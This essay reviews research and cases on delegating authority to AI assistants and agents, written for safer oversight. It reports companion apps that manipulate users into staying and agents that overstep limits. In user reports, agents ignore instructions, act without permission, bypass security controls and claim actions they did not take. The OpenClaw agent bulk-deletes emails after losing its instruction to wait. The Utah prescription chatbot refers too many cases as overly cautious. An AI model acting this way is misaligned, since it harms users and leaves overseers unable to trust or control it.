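Curiosity and anger seem to have kept people talking in different ways. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of "one more thing", as people stayed to find out what it was. Anger was associated with more messages and words but not more time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. Many people were just being polite, even to a companion that had pretended to grab them by the arm. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself, because participants rated their feelings afterwards and the researchers did not assign feelings at random.

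In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so a long relationship isn't necessary, at least for tactics that exploit curiosity. The abstract describes the participants as 3,300 nationally representative adults, but the first experiment did not use a representative sample. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app instead of chatting.

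That third experiment measured how the tactics might harm the firm. Coercive restraint and emotional neglect made people more inclined to quit the app, criticize it to others and hold the company legally liable. "One more thing" had no detectable effect on any of these, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. If these stated intentions reflect real behavior, the tactic that keeps people longest harms the company least, so competition for users won't eliminate it.

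Some "one more thing" messages are useful to a user who is leaving. Marta would want to hear that check-in closes in an hour. The message becomes manipulative when the assistant withholds that information to keep her in the conversation. An assistant with something useful to add can include it in its goodbye.

### Whether attachment leads people to grant more authority

Marta might raise an assistant's limits because she enjoys its company, even if it used no such tactics. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that users of companion apps already let the apps judge personal matters, such as whether a worry about a relationship is justified.

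The best experimental evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. People with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, a measure that includes acting on the AI's advice. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with the colder versions. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, and the warmest put some people off.

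Acting on advice is different from handing over a decision, and no experiment appears to have tested directly whether attachment makes people grant an AI system more authority. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people who trust an agent more want it to automate more, but this is a correlation and concerns trust rather than attachment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that linked trust to attachment, but in its analysis trust helped to explain attachment, whereas this argument requires attachment to explain trust. Maier and colleagues' participants trusted the AI more but did not change what they did with their money.

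An extension of Kirk and colleagues' design could test directly whether attachment leads people to delegate more. After a month with a warm or a cold assistant, participants would receive a real budget and decide how much of it the assistant could spend without asking. They would need to know that the two versions were equally competent, so that fondness was the only reason to trust one more. If the warm group set higher spending limits, attachment would be a risk to delegation as well as to well-being.

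### Disclosing the goal and who pays

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of telling people what a chatbot is trying to do. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies while hiding its aim. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

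Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 when people saw the instructions. The AI label made no difference because nearly everyone knew they had talked to an AI even without it (98% to 99% in every group). Seeing the instructions made people argue back more but did not make them noticeably angrier. The researchers chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive, so the figures don't apply to policies in general.

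Salvi and colleagues' shoppers also received a warning, but the share who chose sponsored books fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. The data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of one, and the two groups took part about three weeks apart rather than being randomly assigned at the same time. The disclosures also differed in content. A "Sponsored" label identified the promoted books but didn't tell people that the chatbot would talk down the others. General warnings seem weak too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on a chatbot that flatters its users in an experiment with 2,610 people. The banners changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

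Marta would probably learn most from a disclosure that quotes the relevant instruction and names the payer, for example, that the booking service earns 12% from these three hotels and has told the assistant to recommend them first. None of these experiments isolated the effect of naming the payer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that disclosure may have less effect as people get used to it, and that a company can misreport its purpose, so someone must be able to check the disclosure against the real instructions. If the bias comes from the model's training, there may be no instruction to quote.

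Full disclosure still left half of the persuasive effect. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals. They didn't test this, but their results indirectly support it. When sponsored books appeared first in the chat but the model described every book neutrally, only 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one. Removing the instruction to persuade made far more difference than disclosure did. A booking service could sell the top position in a list of hotels and still keep the sponsor's interests out of the assistant's advice.

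### Leaving without pressure

Auditors could easily repeat the farewell experiments to test this safeguard, by saying goodbye a few hundred times after every update and reading the replies. After a neutral goodbye, people in the experiments left within about 16 seconds on average, and Flourish's record shows that a commercial app can operate without pressuring users to stay. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that kept expressing needs, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. An audit of first conversations would miss much of this behavior, so auditors should also test long-standing accounts.

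When Marta leaves, she withdraws the assistant's authority as well as closing the chat. Her withdrawal should take effect before the assistant replies, and the reply should contain only what she needs to know, such as a hotel booking that is still unpaid. The reply needn't be curt. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

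An assistant may have a good reason to object to being switched off in the middle of a task. If it has canceled Marta's old flight but not yet booked the new one, it should tell her, because this concerns her trip. Appealing to its own feelings or to their past work together would be illegitimate.

### No reward for time spent

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, all of which grow with use. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this gives companies a motive for manipulative replies when users say goodbye, but the audit can't show that the motive causes the replies. Of the three apps that carried advertisements, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation, but Chai had the lowest of the five commercial companions. Flourish differs from the others in its purpose and design as well as its incentives. The researchers don't know whether developers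 wrote these replies into the apps or whether training produced them unintentionally.

Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests how training could reward relationship-seeking even if developers never measure how long people use a model. In the first session, people rated warm versions about 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and people did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. Developers usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

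Ending rewards for time spent would therefore be only a partial remedy. Developers could also train models on ratings that people give after weeks of use, or on whether users finished their tasks. The trial supports this reasoning, but it didn't include retraining a model on long-term ratings to test whether the model would then do less to encourage attachment. In Marta's case, time spent may not be the main problem, because a booking service gains more from an expensive hotel than from a long chat. An assistant trained with rewards for bookings that customers still approved of after the trip would serve her better.

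### A separate channel for widening scope

An assistant should be able to ask for a higher cap, but Marta shouldn't have to decide in the same conversation. Only 22% of shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' persuasion group reported noticing any bias, so she can't count on recognizing pressure when it happens. With a separate channel, the assistant could only send a request to a settings page that it can't edit, where Marta would see her current limits, her past spending and how often the assistant had asked before.

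Moving the decision to another screen is unlikely to be enough. In the DeepMind and policy-chatbot experiments, people were still influenced when they recorded their final opinions on a form after the conversation. A day's delay might counter false urgency, but it would do less to reverse changed beliefs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite studies in which the effects of persuasive conversations lasted for weeks. The decision screen therefore needs information that the assistant didn't select, such as prices from an independent search.

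These experiments didn't compare different ways of changing an agent's limits, but such a test would be simple. An assistant could ask every participant for a higher limit, and researchers could randomly assign them to answer in the chat, on a plain settings page, or on a page with independent prices and a day's delay. Some requests should be in the user's interest, because a channel that blocks every increase would also block the useful ones.

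A delay is clearly a problem when Marta is stranded at an airport at midnight and every room is above her cap. She should be able to approve that one booking immediately without raising the cap, because one urgent trip is rarely a good reason to let the assistant spend more on every later trip.

### Added protection for minors and people in distress

The participants in the experiments on goodbyes and attachment were adults. De Freitas and colleagues note that adolescents make up a large share of companion users and may be more vulnerable to emotional influence, but leave studying them to future research. A tactic that has a small effect on adults could have a larger one on a 14-year-old.

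Averages can hide harm among adults too. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned to talk about emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, though no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. But 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the AI less, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They expect one more person to develop this pattern for every 11 who discuss emotional subjects with a warm version of the AI instead of politics with a cold one. The risk is probably greater for people in distress, since *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that attachment is more dangerous when someone relies heavily on an AI and has little human support.

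An assistant could refuse to widen its scope while a user seems to be in crisis, and direct them to a person who can help. A child's account could require a parent's approval for any new permission. Both rules depend on the system recognizing who needs protection. Detecting distress means analyzing very private conversations, and any detector will miss some people and wrongly restrict others. A wrongly restricted adult may lose control of her own affairs when she urgently needs to book a flight home.

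Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving everyone the protections that place little burden on competent adults. An app can protect a lonely teenager without checking her age by saying goodbye neutrally and never pleading with her to keep it. Age checks and extra approvals could then apply mainly to spending, where a parent can set a low cap and see every purchase without reading the child's conversations.

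## Records and cases from delegation in practice

In the experiments on manipulation, researchers chose the task, the AI system and the moment when something could go wrong. Records of real use show what people choose to delegate and which limits hold outside an experiment. Unlike the controlled trials, these records rarely include a comparison group, so they can't show whether people would have done better deciding for themselves.

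### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents, three of them centered on coding. A language model picked out 4,367 posts in which an agent had carried out delegated work in a way the user did not expect. The researchers told it to ignore cases where the agent was unable to do the job. The posts described 6,623 separate failures in 23 categories, ten of which appear below. The percentages are shares of those failures, not of posts or of tasks given to agents.

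| What the agent did | Reports | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 679 | 10.3% |
| Widened the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Acted without needed permission | 276 | 4.2% |
| Exposed information | 163 | 2.5% |
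| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked needlessly | 81 | 1.2% |
| Gave sub-agents too much work or access | 42 | 0.6% |

Users reported agents acting without permission more than three times as often as agents asking needlessly. This doesn't show that agents should ask more, because few people would write a post about a needless question that took a few seconds to answer. Marta's assistant could ask her a hundred needless questions for every purchase it made without permission, and she might still complain only about the purchase.

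The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read descriptions of five of the failures, said whether they had experienced them, and rated how serious and how noticeable they were. The share of people who had experienced a failure had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often it appeared on Reddit. For example, 13 of 16 people had experienced excessive flattery or apology, which made up only 1.3% of the Reddit failures. Nobody had mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure of their own. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so these estimates are rough too, but the survey shows that how often people complain about a failure is a poor guide to how often it happens.

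Complaints also leave out failures that users don't notice. Participants tended to rate a failure as more serious if they thought it would be hard to spot, as with bypassing security controls and acting without permission. Marta would see at once that her assistant was flattering her, but she might never learn that it had given a hotel-search agent access to her inbox.

People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than those who had only read about it, and were more willing to delegate again. Perhaps they had learned to deal with it. But the researchers recruited frequent users, so the survey missed anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience.

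People who had experienced a failure most often suggested changing the agent's instructions (36% of their suggestions). People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest changing its permissions. Instructions are quicker to change, but changing them is a weak remedy when the agent has just ignored an instruction.

The counts are probably too low, because in a check on 95 posts the language model rarely raised a false alarm but missed about a third of the failures that people found. The trend is also hard to interpret. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of reports in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026. Agents may have improved, but the share could also have fallen because people complained more about other problems, and reports of agents wasting time and money did rise.

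### Who decides in logged sessions

Company logs include sessions that nobody complained about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

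This looks like a sensible division, but the percentages give every decision the same weight. A single execution decision, such as running a command that deletes a database, can matter more than the whole plan. The planning figure may also overstate how much control users had. In the trial with analysts, people formally made the choices but mostly followed the agent's preference, and a transcript can't show what they would have chosen without it.

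Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, with about eight when users made most of the execution decisions and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. A user who approved every action would therefore face around ten requests per instruction, which helps explain why people turn to standing rules.

Each instruction from users whom the model rated as experts in the task led to 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Their sessions also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of sessions rated novice succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, so the experts weren't simply choosing easier tasks. But the model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was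 whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that began with a misunderstanding could lower both ratings.

The study leaves out sessions that ran without a user present, although these make up a substantial share of activity and are where limits matter most. Anthropic can't see whether anyone used the finished work, and outside researchers can't repeat the analysis because the transcripts are private.

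An earlier Anthropic study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, looked at how people supervise the same product. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This saves time, but it protects people only from actions they can see and stop before they do damage. Selection may also explain part of the difference, because people for whom the tool worked badly are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

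People can hand over a decision to an AI without setting up an agent. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for patterns they called disempowering, in which the AI could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A user might ask what to say to a partner and send the AI's message word for word. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential for distorted actions in one in 6,000. These rates are low, but people have many millions of conversations with a popular assistant. Users also tended to rate conversations with disempowering potential more favorably than others, so ratings alone would not lead a developer to fix the problem.

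A model judged the potential for distortion from the text, so the study shows little about what people did afterwards or would have done otherwise. Someone who sends the AI's message unchanged may have thought about it carefully. The risk is that she doesn't think of herself as delegating, and so has set no scope, spending cap or end date.

### How organizations divide authority

Organizations usually decide more deliberately what an AI system may do. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners. About a third worked on safety-critical or regulated systems such as driver assistance, defense surveillance and underwater vehicles. Within a single organization, AI's authority varied by task. One company let agents analyze and modernize old software on their own but kept important architectural decisions for people. At a maker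 of driver-assistance systems, AI had little authority over the design of the whole system, more over the construction of components, and a growing amount over changes to small modules.

The architect at that company aims for no more than one failure per 100 million hours. By the formula for clean runs, showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of continuous operation. The architect told the researchers that the tools and methods to establish that level of safety don't yet exist. It is therefore more realistic to restrict AI to parts that engineers can check separately than to wait for it to build up a long enough record.

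The limits on delegation had different sources. A bank's own policy required a person to be involved in every use of AI. In defense, national law made a human responsible for lethal decisions, regardless of what the technology could do. A government digital service had few formal rules and was still writing its policies while about 94% of its staff used AI daily. Its developers masked personal data before it reached the model. As long as the masking works, this limit holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions.

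According to one consultant, engineers gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. During a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and set off its kill switch. The rule requiring engineers to retest before widening the vehicle's authority failed because people could skip it, while the kill switch worked without anyone having to remember to use it.

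The interviews are better evidence of how organizations think about authority than of what works. The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations, and people may describe their employers' safeguards generously. Bosch and colleagues propose that organizations run into trouble when they delegate more authority than their checks can support, and create needless friction when they have more checks than that authority requires. This is plausible, but they did not compare failure rates between organizations, and they leave the idea for others to test.

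Public opinion also varies with the decision. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, about 70% of US adults said AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. About two thirds said it should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Such surveys show where people oppose any use of AI, but "a role" could mean either flagging a claim for an official or stopping someone's payments. A survey question about delegation would have to specify who makes the final decision and how a person could challenge it.

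### An agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, a Windows Central article drawing on her posts, reports that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The software then compressed the earlier material to make room, a step called compaction, and by Yue's account her original instruction disappeared in the process.

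The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

Accounts differ on the damage. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records that it "attempted" to delete them. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who told a conference that Yue had lost her entire inbox. The cause is also uncertain. Yue had tried to remove every instruction that told the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one.

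Whatever the exact cause, the instruction to wait failed, and nothing else prevented the agent from using the delete function. The trial on a test inbox also failed as a safeguard because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Trying to stop the agent from a phone didn't work. Shutting it down at the computer did, but by then it had begun deleting messages. If the mail account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

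Afterwards, the agent apologized and saved a rule in its memory requiring it to get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than an instruction in a conversation, but it still works only if the model follows it. Marta should rely on permissions instead, and check that she can switch her assistant off from wherever she is likely to be.

The case became famous because of Yue's job, and her post drew almost ten million views. The news rarely covers inboxes that agents sort without trouble or deletions that owners never notice. A single incident can't show how often such deletions happen, which is one reason to turn documented cases into repeatable tests, as AuthorizationBench does.

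### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, which the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The state set limits before the chatbot began work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) restricts it to renewing, for 30, 60 or 90 days, drugs that a clinician has already prescribed and that are on a fixed list of about 190. The chatbot may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

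The system verifies the patient's identity, checks a photograph of the medication against a national prescription database, and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. Under the agreement, patients can ask for a doctor at any point, pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one, and the system must refer cases that are complex or contain conflicting information. Before using the system, patients must learn that it is AI, how the company will use their data, and how to complain to the state. The company may not sell their data or use it for advertising. Either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time, and anyone the system harms keeps the right to sue.

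Review loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. This resembles the staged widening of scope that Weber and Taneja recommend, but the numbers are small. Even if none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%. The doctors' checks in that phase would also hide the system's own errors.

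Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, all from its first phase. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting approval by either doctor raises the agreement rate to 97%. This count is biased in the system's favor because the second doctor saw only cases where the first had disagreed. A second review of the cases where the first doctor agreed might have produced new objections.

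Neither doctor endorsed the remaining 3% on the information the system had collected. In the first phase, a doctor can hold those renewals back, but in the second they would go to the pharmacy before any doctor saw them. If each of the next 1,000 patients made one request and the rates stayed the same, about 22 such renewals would go through unless a pharmacist stepped in. The agreement's version of the second phase is clearly better than the one Fierce Healthcare describes, in which only 10% of cases are checked and most of the 22 would go undiscovered.

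The system more often erred by being too cautious. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of the referrals they reviewed overly cautious. Starting cautiously makes sense because a wrong renewal could cause internal bleeding, while a needless referral takes some of the patient's time. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would also make sense, but doctors would not have reviewed the adjusted system, so the count of 250 patients should start again.

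Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent review. No one compared the chatbot's renewals with ordinary ones. The company notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so a chatbot that asks about side effects every time might be safer than the usual process. The state could test this by randomly assigning requests to the chatbot or to a doctor's office and comparing missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. About three months into the pilot, a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit.

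Doctors objected both to the delegation and to how the state arranged it. In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that 11 board members wanted the program halted and that the five AI specialists overseeing it included no doctors. The board's chair, speaking for himself, pointed out that the program's drug list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed an ulcer since the last prescription. The American College of Physicians added that a doctor handling a renewal request may discover that the patient's condition has worsened.

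According to News From The States, the state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still approving every renewal, but said it could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks. It also maintained that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. Perrone reports that several drugs have since come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The objections therefore led to a narrower scope, as they should in a limited delegation, though it would have been better to hear them before the launch.

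So far, the limit that has held is a doctor's approval of each renewal, so the first five months can't show whether the drug list and referral rules would protect patients without it. Even so, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI. The expansion shows political support for the approach, but each new system needs its own evidence.

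### An arbitrator that drafts the decision

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system began with construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone, so it never has to judge whether a witness is telling the truth. The AI analyzes the claims and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it, and signs the final award.

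Formally, the AI only recommends, but its real authority depends on whether the arbitrator goes back to the documents or just reads a well-argued draft. Earlier experiments with fact-checkers and analysts suggest that an arbitrator might overrule a good draft out of overconfidence, or might adopt its framing of the dispute without noticing.

The arbitrator's review before signing matters more here than it would in a court, because appeals offer little protection. US courts can set aside an arbitration award for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but not usually for getting the facts or the law wrong. A useful test would be to have some arbitrators decide a case before seeing the AI's draft and others after seeing it, and compare the awards. The association could also publish how often arbitrators change the outcome and how many planted errors they catch.

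### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple automated calculation to work out welfare debts. It compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and used that average to calculate a debt.

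Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging would assign her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and the government would demand back money she had been entitled to. A federal judge later found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

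A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves, often by contacting employers. The scheme removed most of that work and left people to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. This in effect reversed escalation, because hard cases went to the people with the least power to resolve them instead of to officials who could investigate.

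The legal limit failed first, because the scheme went ahead even though government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way would not be lawful without new legislation. Appeals then helped individuals but did not stop the wider use of averaging. In 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled against debts based on the method. An appeal by the department might have produced a binding judgment, but it did not appeal those rulings and continued to use averaging on everyone else. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

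The inquiry could obtain internal documents and question officials under oath, so its evidence is unusually good. But governments hold such inquiries after disasters, so they reveal little about how often automated decisions go well. Robodebt also failed differently from the agent in Yue's inbox, which did something she had forbidden. The Robodebt software did what officials had designed it to do. The problem was that the department was delegating a power it did not have, and testing whether the software stayed within its instructions would not have revealed this.

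## Proposed standards and laws on limits and disclosure

The Robodebt software followed its instructions, but the delegation behind it was unlawful. Several recent proposals therefore set conditions for the whole arrangement, including who may grant authority, who can check how an agent uses it, and who is liable when something goes wrong. Existing laws cover only part of this, because they mostly protect people from other people's automated decisions and offer less to a principal like Marta, who is delegating her own.

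### Three proposals for limiting authority

Three papers from 2026 agree that a person should set an agent's limits in advance and keep the power to intervene, but they differ on what should determine how much authority the agent gets.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework in which an agent's access depends mainly on the task. Agents doing routine work have standing permissions, but agents in high-stakes fields such as healthcare get access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. The framework also requires whoever delegates to keep assessing the agent, be able to replace it partway through the task, and be able to audit what it did. The arrangement must work in large markets of agents and survive the failure of any one of them.

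The framework also restricts which tasks to delegate. Under what the paper calls contract-first decomposition, a principal delegates a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise splits it into parts until someone can check each one. Marta can check a train ticket against her calendar, but she can't verify "keep this client happy". She could split that into replying within a day, confirming the meeting and quoting the agreed price, but the assistant could do all three and still leave the client unhappy. She has to handle whatever the checks leave out herself. For highly subjective tasks, the paper similarly has a person keep specifying what counts as a good result.

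Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for chains in which agents hire other agents. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the principal for renewed authority. Marta would then not have to find out which of four agents lost her hotel booking. Since software can't pay damages, a company would have to take on the liability its agent accepts, which would give it a reason to be careful about which other agents that agent hires. The framework also lets users withdraw consent at any time, but subject to "exit penalties". Paying for work already done is fair, but a large penalty could make Marta keep an assistant she no longer trusts.

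Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* starts from the relationship between the user and the system. Delegation to a reliable agent can still be illegitimate, for example if the agent's authority came from default settings or from terms of service that nobody read. Mateescu proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation and suggests features that would indicate whether a product meets them. Most of these features could be present without working, so the last column of the table adds a possible test of each.

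| Condition | Features Mateescu suggests looking for | A test of whether they work |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Detailed permissions, a way to revoke them | Users can say correctly what they have authorized |
| Bounded scope | Spending limits, task boundaries, escalation | The agent stays in scope under pressure |
| Intelligible oversight | Activity logs, explanations, summaries | Users find a planted error by reading the log |
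| Contestability | Override, rollback, appeal | Users can reverse an action before it does harm |
| Preserved human capacities | Periodic reviews, active confirmations | Users can still do or judge the work unaided |

Mateescu illustrates the conditions with Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which books restaurants and buys tickets in the background. Mateescu counts it as authorized because the user starts each task, and as bounded because it works with specific tasks and services. The paper describes what the product would need for oversight and contestability, but does not check whether the product meets those requirements.

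The fifth condition is the most debatable. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, but people who find such thinking difficult may use AI more. An adult may also be content to forget how to compare train fares. Losing a skill matters more when the principal needs it to judge the agent's work or to take over in an emergency, so requiring her to keep those skills makes more sense than requiring her to keep all of them.

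*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes that an agent's permissions should shrink as the evidence for trusting it weakens or the assumptions behind that evidence become less certain. Under this proposal, accountable people must decide in advance which actions need review and which the agent may never take. The agent works within this policy and has no say in writing it.

Under the earlier rule for clean runs, 200 clean bookings justified letting Marta's assistant buy tickets of up to $200 unsupervised when each review cost $3. Suppose the vendor then replaces the model, and the new version has so far replayed 60 of those bookings, all without a mistake. By Dykstra's principle, the cap should drop to $60 until the replay is finished. The drop should also be prompt, and Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time a system takes to detect that its old evidence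 no longer applies. An auditor could measure this by changing a tool permission or model version without warning and timing how long the agent keeps its old authority.

The evidence must also come from somewhere other than the agent. A coding agent that writes a patch, writes the tests for it and certifies the results is checking its own work. A check by a second model helps little if that model uses the same prompts, tools and data. Dykstra is stricter with software than with colleagues because institutions have had centuries to develop ways of holding people accountable. A colleague can be questioned or dismissed, works at a pace that reviewers can follow, and usually admits to being unsure. An agent produces work faster than anyone can review it, sounds equally fluent whether or not it has good grounds, and may follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page.

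A drawback of shrinking permissions is that evidence tends to be scarcest in unusual conditions, when the principal may most need help. During a rail strike, an assistant with no record of handling strikes would lose its authority while Marta was stuck on a platform. Dykstra's example of a cyber-defense agent suggests a solution. The agent may contain an attack temporarily on its own, but needs an operator's confirmation to change security policy permanently. Marta's assistant could likewise hold a refundable room during the strike and leave other decisions to her.

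None of the three papers tests its proposal, so the case for each rests on argument and on evidence from elsewhere.

### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) examines how US law handles this and what that implies for using AI systems to help govern AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of great importance. Courts often can't judge whether an agency got the science right, but they can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its actual reasons rather than a justification invented later. Agencies must also publish proposed rules and respond to comments from the people affected.

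Caputo would let an AI system research and propose the threshold at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation, provided it had clear guidance and an accountable person accepted or rejected the result. An AI could also decide how to divide a company's testing budget among risks, with a person approving any large shift. Some matters, including critical risk thresholds and the use of autonomous AI in war, might be off limits unless people gave significant instruction and oversight.

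The duty to give reasons is hard to transfer to an AI system. An official can testify under oath about why an agency acted, but a language model's account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, as Tomašev and colleagues also warn. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the process was sound. Caputo suggests that techniques for inspecting models could eventually reveal more about an AI system's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Until they do, it is safer to check the evidence an agent used than to rely on its explanation of that evidence.

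In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute that gives the agency its power. By analogy, Marta's assistant shouldn't have the final say on whether "book my business trips" includes a weekend with a client.

Public comment matters when a delegation affects people who never agreed to it. Utah's prescription pilot had already begun when doctors raised the danger of renewing blood thinners, and a comment period would have let the state hear this before launch. It would also have delayed the pilot, but such a delay is reasonable for prescriptions, though it would be absurd for train tickets.

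### Decisions that AI companies reserve for people

AI companies are delegating more of their research to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad request while people supervise. People review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. Senior staff still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

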